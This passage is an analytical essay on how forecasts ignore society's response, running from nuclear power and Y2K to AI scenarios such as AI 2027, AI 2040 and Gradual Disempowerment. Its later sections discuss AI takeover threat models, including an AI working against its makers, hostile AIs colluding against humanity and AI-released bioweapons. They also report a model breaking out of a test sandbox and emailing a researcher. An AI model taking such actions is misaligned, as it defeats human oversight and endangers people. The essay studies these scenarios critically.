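France provides a rough comparison. A 1973 French report forecast demand of 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, according to Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, but actual demand was about 430 billion. French planners misjudged demand slightly more than Lane did, yet France kept building, and by 2000 about three-quarters of its electricity came from reactors. Lower-than-expected demand alone therefore doesn't explain why the American share stayed so small. One institutional difference is that opponents had fewer ways to delay a plant in France, but the countries also differed in resources, since France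 had little cheap coal.

The response to nuclear power thus explains at most the 3.39 in the table, and probably much less, since that figure also reflects coal prices, inflation and bottlenecks. Lane assumed that reactors would run at 69 percent of capacity, but they ran at 88 percent in 2000, which hides part of the shortfall. The forecast implied about 690 gigawatts of capacity, and the country built only a seventh of that.

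Lane also listed other organisations' forecasts for nuclear power in 2000, measured in quads (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units of heat). Reactors used about 8 quads that year. Westinghouse, which sold reactors, had forecast 94, and most of the others had forecast between 35 and 75. A 1974 Ford Foundation study did better because it described several futures. It projected 43 quads if past growth continued, 11 if energy policy changed to aim for national self-sufficiency, and 3 if it changed to put the environment first. The first projection was about five times too high, while the two that assumed a change in policy were much closer, though neither was exact.

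### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is harder to classify. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked world population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources such as metals and fuels. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. They also wrote that people could change course, and included model runs in which this happened. The book's warning was therefore conditional, although many readers took it as a prophecy.

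EUISS lists the book among failed forecasts and objects that its World3 model used world totals and rough averages, and left out changes in behaviour. The objection about averages is fair, but the one about behaviour is only partly fair, because World3 included many reactions. As incomes rose, people in the model wanted fewer children, and when food ran short, investment moved into farming. But the team fixed the rules for these reactions in advance, based largely on the twentieth century up to 1970, and the model had no prices. In a real market, a copper shortage raises the price, so mining companies look for more copper and manufacturers switch to aluminium. This was the economist Julian Simon's main argument against forecasts of scarcity. World3's weakness resembles the one Lucas found in economic models, where people react but their way of reacting never changes.

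The team did test more hopeful assumptions, such as doubling the stock of resources, but growth still ended in those runs, only differently, for example through pollution. Critics at the University of Sussex replied that the team had modelled new technology as a few one-time improvements. They found that the collapse could be put off if technology improved a little every year in every part of the model. The dispute was therefore about how fast people would respond and how long they could keep it up. Running the model could not settle this, because both sides had to supply the rates themselves.

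*The Limits to Growth* (1972) included a table that divided known reserves of each resource by yearly use. Known oil reserves would last 31 years if use stayed constant and 20 years if it kept growing. Critics later mocked the book for predicting that oil would be gone by 1992, and it is now best known for that prediction, which it did not make. The table treated reserves as fixed, but oil companies found more oil, especially after prices rose in 1973, and known reserves are larger now than they were in 1972.

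World population has grown much more slowly than it would have if the trend at the time of *The Limits to Growth* had continued. In 1972 there were about 3.8 billion people, and the number was growing by about 2 percent a year. At that rate there would be about 11 billion in 2026, but there are a little over 8 billion. Most of the difference comes from people choosing smaller families as incomes, schooling and contraception spread, which the book's model partly included. A small part of it was a response to forecasts. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced how Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, drew on work in the style of *The Limits to Growth* for population projections that helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy, a response that itself did great harm.

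It is too early to judge the book's central claim right or wrong, because the decline in its standard run comes in the twenty-first century.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, forecasts of the consequences ranged from a nuisance to the failure of banks and power grids. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent. Companies and governments checked and repaired their programs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Department of Commerce estimated that this work cost about $100 billion in the United States alone.

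EUISS counts the Y2K warning as a "successful warning", one that led people to prevent what it described. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point to countries and small firms that had done little to prepare and had little more trouble than the rest. But those countries relied less on old computer systems, and many bought software that others had already fixed.

Yardeni's forecast required that unrepaired programs fail and that the failures spread faster than people could fix them. There is good evidence for the first condition. Programmers found and corrected real faults, and some of those they missed did harm. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error for months. The second condition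 looks doubtful, because those who started repairs late did not visibly suffer, as they should have if failures had spread that fast. The repairs probably explain why payrolls and pensions arrived on time, but they do much less to explain why there was no recession, since there might not have been one even without them.

The ozone layer is a clearer example than the computers that people repaired in 1999, because scientists could check each step with measurements that don't exist for the computers. They measured the chlorine that reached the upper atmosphere from CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and observed the damage it did. After governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs, the amount in the air stopped rising and then fell.

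### Warnings that changed little for decades

In the cases so far, forecasters mostly underestimated society's response, but it is just as easy to find cases in which expecting no change would have been right.

American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because it made engines run better. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and newspapers covered the story widely. At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public so slowly that nearly every car would be using it before the government recognised the danger. The companies suspended sales for a few months. An official committee then found no sufficient reason for a ban and recommended more research, most of which the industry funded.

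Henderson correctly forecast both the harm and the delay in responding to it. The United States did not start to reduce the lead in petrol until the 1970s, so a forecaster in 1925 who assumed that the law would stay the same would have been right for about fifty years. The reductions began partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The average level of lead in the blood of young American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 3 in the early 1990s, which shows how much an earlier response could have achieved.

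The danger from lead had several features that Schubert says make timely action unlikely. The harm was slow and invisible, and the firms that profited from lead also produced most of the evidence on its safety.

Even a much shorter delay can matter when the damage is hard to reverse, as it was for the cod off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada. During the 1980s, inshore fishermen reported that the fish were getting smaller and scarcer. Government scientists, who relied partly on the catches of large offshore trawlers, believed at first that the stock was growing. When they corrected their estimates at the end of the decade, they advised cutting the quota by about half. The government, worried about jobs, cut it by roughly a tenth. In 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work, and the closure officially lasted until 2024. Like the insurer in the bank fraud model,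 the government responded strongly only after the most important loss had occurred.

Society has put great effort into responding to climate change, with weak results so far. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius. Later research has confirmed that figure fairly closely. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and subsidies helped make solar power cheap. Yet the world's yearly emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since 1979. A forecaster who assumed that year that governments would do nothing about emissions would have been only moderately wrong about today's level.

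### What graded collections show

These cases don't show how often forecasters make the static-world error. People remember the thousand reactors because the number looks absurd now, and leaded petrol because the delay was so long. They seldom mention forecasts that ignored society's response and were still roughly right. Collections in which someone graded every forecast are closer to a representative sample.

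Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at most, and expertise in the particular field did not help. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if forecasters tend to leave out society's response.

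But the forecasters would probably have done worse on effects than on inventions anyway, because a predicted effect can normally come true only if the invention arrives first. If half of all predicted inventions arrive, and forecasters are right about the effects of 80 percent of those, only 40 percent of their predictions about effects will come true. That is lower than the 50 percent for inventions, even though the forecasters judged society's response well.

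Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that the status quo would continue and predictions of change. Within Wise's collection, at least, this is evidence against treating every assumption of stability as a mistake.

The best-known collection of past technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 percent of the items had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The figure was about 80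 percent in computers and communication and below about 50 percent in every other field.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list. They gave odds of up to five to one, or about 83 percent, to innovations on a second, "less likely" list, so they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely.

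Of the four items that did worst, only the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining failed mainly for social reasons. American engineers had tested the idea, but people did not want the fallout, and the test ban treaty of 1963, signed four years before the book came out, forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Two of the other items were about human hibernation, for days or for months, which nobody has learned how to do. The fourth was cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles, which faced a severe technical problem, although a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also limited such systems.

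Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, identifies another item that people could have had but didn't want, the automated grocery or department store. But Kay's main explanation for the misses is technical. Anyone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than arrived, and only electronics would have advanced faster than they expected. On this evidence, most of the failed forecasts on the list went wrong because they didn't foresee that technological progress would slow down, and leaving out society's response was a smaller fault.

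Kahn and Wiener's list is a poor test of whether social predictions do worse than technical ones, because they meant it as a list of technical innovations. Its items are also not independent. Cheaper electronics helped several predictions about computers and communication come true at once, so the 80 percent may reflect one good judgement that the graders counted many times. Kahn and Wiener's wider pictures of society are even harder to grade. They called these pictures "surprise-free projections" and warned that such a projection might be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a one in a hundred chance of happening.

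Accuracy scores also depend heavily on who does the grading. Albright's judges disagreed widely about how many of the forecasts had come true, especially where the wording was vague, as with "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that well over three-quarters of his own predictions were right, but the programmer Dan Luu graded them independently and put the figure at 7 percent. Muehlhauser also points out that the 45 percent figure means little without knowing how other informed people of 1967 would have done on the same questions.

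The worst flaw in these collections, for studying the static-world error, is that they give the same mark to a danger that people averted and a danger that never existed. Many futurists wanted their forecasts to prove wrong because people had acted on them. Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, a review of the field for the US Navy's research office, describes their major purpose as making sure that many of the events they forecast "never come to pass". A fair grader would have to record the condition attached to each forecast and first check whether it had held. Kennedy's warning would then not be counted, because governments partly succeeded.

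## What AI scenarios hold fixed and what they let change

Three long texts have shaped much of the recent argument about where AI is heading, and each makes different assumptions about how society will react. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

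In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues). It describes how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence (AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task) until 2040. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

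The table classifies how each text treats seven parts of society. "Fixed" means the part stays as it was, or reacts without changing anything that matters. "Responsive" means events in the text cause it to change. "Authors' decision" means the writers changed it because they wanted to explore the result. Telling the last two apart takes judgement, since the writers of a story also choose its events. "Defenders" are the people and organisations that protect society from attacks and from AI that goes wrong.

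| | AI 2027 | AI 2040 | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Mostly fixed. Congress issues subpoenas but never restrains the leading company. | Authors' decision. A US–China agreement governs chips and data centres. | Responsive. Regulators write new rules as new dangers appear. |
| Government action | Responsive, until the authors decide one crucial vote. | Authors' decision for the United States, which makes only good choices. | Responsive. Agencies act sector by sector and can revoke licences. |
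| Markets | Responsive. Share prices, hiring and start-ups react to each new model. | Responsive, within limits on growth that the authors chose. | Responsive but slow. Firms need decades to reorganise. |
| Public opinion | Responsive, but it changes the outcome in only one ending. | Responsive before the deal. Afterwards the authors have voters follow good advice from AI. | Responsive but slow. Norms change as use spreads. |
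| Rival firms | Fixed gap of three to nine months. Rivals do lobby, and in one ending they merge with the leader. | Authors' decision. The agreement lets rivals catch up. | Responsive. Careless firms lose customers and licences. |
| Defenders | Mostly fixed outside the leading company. | Authors' decision. Researchers get about a decade to make AI safe. | Responsive. Engineers develop new controls as AI spreads. |
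| Other states | Responsive in China's case. America's allies mostly protest. | Responsive. China agrees because it is behind, and may cheat. | The authors leave out military AI. |

### Government and law in AI 2027

The government in AI 2027 reacts early and repeatedly. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts working for the Department of Defense in late 2026. After China steals one of its models in February 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. In October a whistleblower tells the New York Times that the newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against its makers. The White House then considers replacing the chief executive and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers.

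Most of these responses make OpenBrain stronger, though. The extra security protects its lead. Officials also tighten the limits on chip exports to China and draw up a plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. They do all this because they are afraid of losing to China. The public is afraid of AI itself, and by July 2027 only 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain while 60 percent disapprove, but for months their opposition wins little beyond job training and unemployment insurance. So the assumption to examine in AI 2027 is that the government acts on its fear of China but mostly not on the public's fear of AI.

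The law hardly changes. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenBrain worries only about the executive branch because Congress and the courts are "too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop". This is a large assumption to justify in a footnote. "Too slow" is the weakest part, because Congress can act fast in an emergency. In March 2020 it passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion roughly two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. "Out of the loop" is more convincing, because everyone knew about the pandemic, whereas OpenBrain keeps its best models secret and only a few dozen officials know what they can do.

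The story then splits on a single vote. In one ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other, two members switch sides, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending by repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next, and added the second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They chose the result of the vote in each ending, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would choose, but even in this story an institution has a chance to respond in time.

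OpenBrain's lead, by contrast, is close to a plain static assumption. The other American companies start three to nine months behind and stay behind. When they ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, in July 2027, it is too late. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague scenario is more likely to be true, but a specific one lets people work through the details, even if each detail is unlikely. On that reading, the size of the gap is an assumption the writers had to choose, and a reader should try others. The AI Futures Project has since done this itself. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two strong rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, because by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

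*AI 2027* also leaves out the public response to its own publication. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Nobody in the story seems to have read anything like it. The writers said they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, so the omission is probably deliberate, and it makes the story partly a warning in Schubert's sense.

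### Buterin's objection

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to AI 2027 in July 2025. He doubted that events would move so fast, but he accepted most of the story for the sake of argument and disputed its last step. In the ending where the race continues, AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and most people die within hours. Buterin objected that the leading AI has by then gained almost unlimited powers, while everyone else can defend themselves about as well as they could in 2025. This is a form of the static-world error in which one side improves and its opponents stay the same.

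Buterin argued that if the strongest AI in AI 2027 can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit the world's buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new diseases. He also imagined a wearable device that makes and injects treatments on the spot, and AI assistants that run on people's own computers, are loyal to them and help them resist manipulation. These defenses would take years to roll out in the world of 2025, where some government offices still use pen and paper, but the world in AI 2027 changes quickly.

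Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin passage by passage. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could build these defences, such as air filters, quickly enough to stop any particular attack. But he didn't expect such a rival to exist, because making an AI trustworthy takes time, probably more than three months, and a company that spends that time falls behind the ones that don't. If the only superintelligences were hostile, the world would have to rely on them for its defences. He also feared that a well-meaning AI six months behind would lose, perhaps because the leader would think of an attack that it had missed.

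Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggested in the discussion that OpenBrain's staff could check whether the filters worked by asking human experts for the 50 best defensive projects and seeing whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and that it is probably pursuing none of them. He said this does not convince the public that OpenAI is evil, because people disagree about what it ought to do. Lukas Finnveden, also a researcher, objected that OpenAI would have to listen if the government and most of civil society pressed it, and that OpenBrain's staff have at least that much power over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose leaders distrust their AI, but in his story they trust it.

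Davidson also pointed out that an attacker who needs factories and robots has to wait for them too, perhaps for years, so defenders who are six months behind may be fine. Finnveden answered that several hostile AIs would have good reason to join forces against humanity and share the proceeds. Another commenter thought one of the AIs might do better by siding with the humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, questioned the claim that defensive AI always keeps pace. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is a reasonable example of a lag in defence, but it doesn't show how long the lag would be once people were dying.

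Buterin is right that a story about 2030 should not leave defenders as they were in 2025, provided at least one capable AI is on their side. Kokotajlo replies that none will be, which replaces the fixed assumption about defences with one about how many companies there are and how trustworthy their AIs are. This is an improvement, because people can check both as events unfold. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead during the takeoff, although at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI.

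Kokotajlo also conceded that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean massacre in the story, which the writers had kept short and simple. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, with a page on the defences people could start building now, a page on where the story would diverge, and a few more on how the AIs would then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the defences, and when. Specifying who would act, and when, is a good test for anyone who thinks a scenario has left out a response.

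### AI 2040 and a critic its authors paid

In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act in time to prevent it. The project's launch post, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

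*Plan A* has an unusual rule, which Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries must behave believably and will try to thwart America if that benefits them. *Plan A* can therefore assume that America does its part in the deal, but it has to explain why China would agree. Its explanation is that China has similar worries about AI and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive.

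The writers assume each side will cheat as much as it can. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace existing chips through customer records and large data centres' electricity use. The writers estimate this would find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Each country could then inspect the other's data centres. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. Arms control treaties also tend to collapse, so the writers have another reason not to plan on fifty years.

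They also consider how their own remedy could make things worse. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that their answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. America might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

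The later part of the scenario relies on the public being more cooperative. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, but voters have already approved a yearly payment to every citizen, which starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander admits that readers may wonder where the political will comes from. The writers answer that people will have very good AI advisers and forecasters and will listen to them.

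A commenter on the launch post doubted the scenario's politics even in the part before the deal with China. In the scenario, both presidential candidates in 2028 try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The commenter asked why neither proposes taking over the AI companies, given that the companies are unpopular, the law offers ways to do it, and the country once banned alcohol. Politicians also tend to see AI and China as separate issues, and a deal with China makes sense only to someone who connects them.

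The AI Futures Project paid a part-time consultant to criticise drafts of AI 2040 and asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections alongside it. The group did not review the published critique. Its first objection is that an optimistic forecast mixes prediction with recommendation. In the scenario, people hand ultimate control of the world to AI in 2040, only two years after AI safety research has become a real science. The format makes it hard to tell whether the writers think this is the best that could happen or merely the best that is politically possible, because it leaves out both what they consider unlikely and what they consider undesirable.

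A scenario can also influence what people think is possible. The writers describe a slowdown that still packs in "five centuries in five years", a pace the critic doubted even enthusiasts for fast progress want. Once prominent safety advocates have recommended that pace, a more cautious proposal may look extreme. The critic had advised the writers to remove every date after the agreement, since the right pace would depend on research results and on what citizens vote for.

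The second objection is that domestic politics may matter more than the race with China. The critic expects AI to disrupt both countries enough to frighten their leaders long before superintelligence arrives. Republicans remember social media companies removing their posts, and Democrats worry about the power of men like Elon Musk, so each party will fear that the other will use AI against it. China's leaders care above all about stability. During the Cold War, Americans argued more about civil rights and Vietnam than about the Soviet Union, and the United States never raced as hard as it could have. (One commenter asked whether Vietnam was really a domestic issue.) The critic also thinks describing the situation as a race could help start one, much as forecasts affect the "trackers" in Palacio-Vera's model.

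Kokotajlo has moved partway towards the critic's position on this point. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July 2026, he said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so this would slow both. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like their plan happening at 5 to 20 percent. Because they are open about how unlikely their chosen response is, AI 2040 is much less misleading than a forecast that assumes the same response without stating it.

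The critic's third objection was that the writers had too readily accepted a sharp takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Anyone in 2010 who had seen the test scores of today's AI would have expected a transformed world, yet apart from the AI companies' revenues, the effects so far have been modest. The critic did not know why. AI may rely more on memory than its scores suggest, or a few slow steps may hold back everything else. The critic's favourite explanation was that clever minds often fail to build on each other's work, as in psychology, where decades of research by able people have added up to disappointingly little.

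Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the other criticisms but was "very unsympathetic" to this one. He has published detailed predictions since 2021 and thinks they have held up well overall. He had expected too much from AI-powered persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had exceeded his forecasts. AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, which he called probably the most important effect.

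His record is a good answer to the charge that he is uncritical. It is weaker evidence for a sharp takeoff, because he earned it during years of fast but fairly steady progress, and Lucas's warning about short-term success applies here too. The strongest part of his reply is the last, that if AI's main effect for now is to improve AI, the rest of the economy could look calm until quite late.

### Speed limits in the normal-technology view

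Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the calm to last much longer. They separate three things that people often treat as one: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products. Methods may improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the benefits and dangers arise when people use AI, and that the limits on use are harder to lift.

One limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 ways organisations use statistics to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old, and the record of newer methods helps explain why. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.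 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

Organisations are also slow to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity, because owners had to redesign factories and retrain workers to benefit. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. And some knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars needed two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road may kill someone.

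Institutions respond in this account, and their responses mostly help. Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Regulators added safeguards to stock exchanges after the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation stopped them.

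Electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to change the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor say we should expect the same of AI. The weak point in their argument is inferring future speeds from past ones, which may be the frozen-rate variant of the static-world error. Factories took so long to benefit from electricity because people had to rebuild them. An AI agent that can rewrite a firm's software and explain the changes to its staff would do some of the reorganising itself, so the delay could shrink as agents improve.

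Generative AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people use AI less intensively and that a computer cost far more. The first point is fair, but the second seems to weaken their case, because a low price is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster. Alexander mentions, in his account of AI 2040, how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. Programmers are an easy case, since they like new tools and can test the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor do expect sectors to adopt AI at different speeds. Even so, a single historical rate can't describe adoption by both programmers and hospitals.

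These scenarios also require institutions to be slow at adopting AI but quick at controlling it. This is possible because adoption requires thousands of firms to change, while a rule may require only one agency. The American stock market regulator approved new trading pauses about five weeks after the flash crash. Regulating steamboats took much longer. They reached the Mississippi in 1811, but Congress did not regulate their boilers until 1838, and it had to pass a stronger law in 1852 after many more explosions.

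Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes military AI because so much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. But in AI 2027, military rivalry leads the government to protect OpenBrain and, later, to waive the usual rules for building factories. The usual limits on speed may be real and still not apply to a government that believes it is in an arms race.

### When institutions adapt and the adaptation is the harm

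In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question the assumption, shared by the optimists and pessimists so far, that a timely response is good news. In their account, people lose control because institutions continually adapt to AI. This does not require a sudden takeoff or an AI that plots against anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture needs human writers and audiences. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution can replace people a little at a time, and every replacement looks sensible when it happens.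 A company that won't replace its workers loses business to competitors that do.

The changes then reinforce each other. As AI produces more of the nation's income, the government can collect its taxes from a few AI companies instead of millions of workers. It has less reason to please the workers and more to please the companies, which can also pay for media that make all this seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. In the terms used here, this is co-evolution in which nearly every response amplifies the effect.

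The comparison with oil also suggests an objection, because Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. It was already a stable one when it found the oil, so countries with strong institutions today might cope equally well. People who still have the vote could use it to secure a share of AI's profits, and trustworthy AI advisers could help them notice what they were losing. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and no country has yet tested whether democracy lasts when the state hardly needs its people.

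AI 2040 depends on governments continuing to make the yearly payment. By the time only 8 percent of Americans work, nearly everyone lives on it, and they can't strike to defend it. Kokotajlo warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments would have less incentive to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed". If a parliament responds to job losses with a generous benefit, a forecaster still has to ask what would keep later parliaments paying it.

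### Can takeoff outrun every response?

The best argument for holding institutions fixed is that they may not have time to change. Alexander fears that the world could go in a year or two from ordinary politics to being controlled by a superintelligence nobody understands, and that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond. As in the bank fraud model, leaving out the response doesn't make the forecast worse if everything important happens before institutions respond.

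AI 2027 illustrates how quickly delays in institutions' responses could come to matter. In the scenario, AI triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods in January 2027, so a law that took a year to pass would arrive after three years' worth of progress at the old speed. By September the multiplier is 50. Almost four years' worth of progress would then occur during four weeks of committee deliberation, and 50 years' worth during the year it took to pass a law.

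The defence depends first on that multiplier. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as a human, which is equivalent to 15 million researchers. They speed up progress only 50-fold because they don't have enough computing power to run their experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues have therefore already allowed for a severe bottleneck, and they call their numbers uncertain. If the true multiplier were 5, AI research would make about 20 weeks of ordinary progress during four weeks of deliberation, and institutions could still affect the outcome.

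It also matters whether AI can gain power before most of society has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply to adoption by millions of users. In AI 2027, Agent-4's successor needs the trust of only a small number of politicians, officials and generals, who consult it every day because those who refuse fall behind. That would avoid most of the limits on diffusion, but not all, because the AI still needs robots before it can do without people. In the story, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that social change will be slower than AI's thinking speed suggests, since humans will still think at their usual pace.

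The speed of the responders need not stay fixed either. Officials with good AI could draft rules, inspect data centres and spot attacks much faster than they do today. This is Buterin's argument applied to governments, and Kokotajlo's answer applies too. The AI helps only if it is not the one the officials need to control.

Finally, the defence assumes that nobody acts before the takeoff begins. But AI 2027 starts in mid-2025, and for most of the next two years events move slowly enough for legislatures to respond. There is a large protest against AI in late 2026, and by February 2027 China has stolen a model that the Pentagon considers a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. A fast takeoff can justify leaving out a new law in the autumn of 2027, but the lack of one in the two years before is a forecast about American politics that needs its own evidence.

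## How institutions have responded to AI since 2024

Since 2024, presidents, judges, investors, voters and a cinema chain have responded to AI on publicly recorded dates. We can therefore ask how long each response took, whether it dampened or amplified AI's effects, and who predicted it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming task that the best model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. In early 2026 that length was doubling every four months, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting company that had worked on AI 2027's timelines. At that rate, the task length doubles three times before an institution with a one-year lag responds.

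### Law and government

A government response usually starts with an event that officials can't ignore. Someone then needs a proposal and the authority to carry it out. A law also needs a majority and often has to survive a lawsuit. A president can skip most of these steps by signing an executive order.

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including in every major operating system and web browser. Researchers had also put it in a restricted environment and told it to try to break out, and it succeeded and emailed a researcher.

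About eight weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency would design a framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* called the order a landmark shift toward caution and thought the reports about Mythos had probably added to officials' concern. Eight weeks is about half a doubling time, which is very fast for a government, but the order created only a voluntary process.

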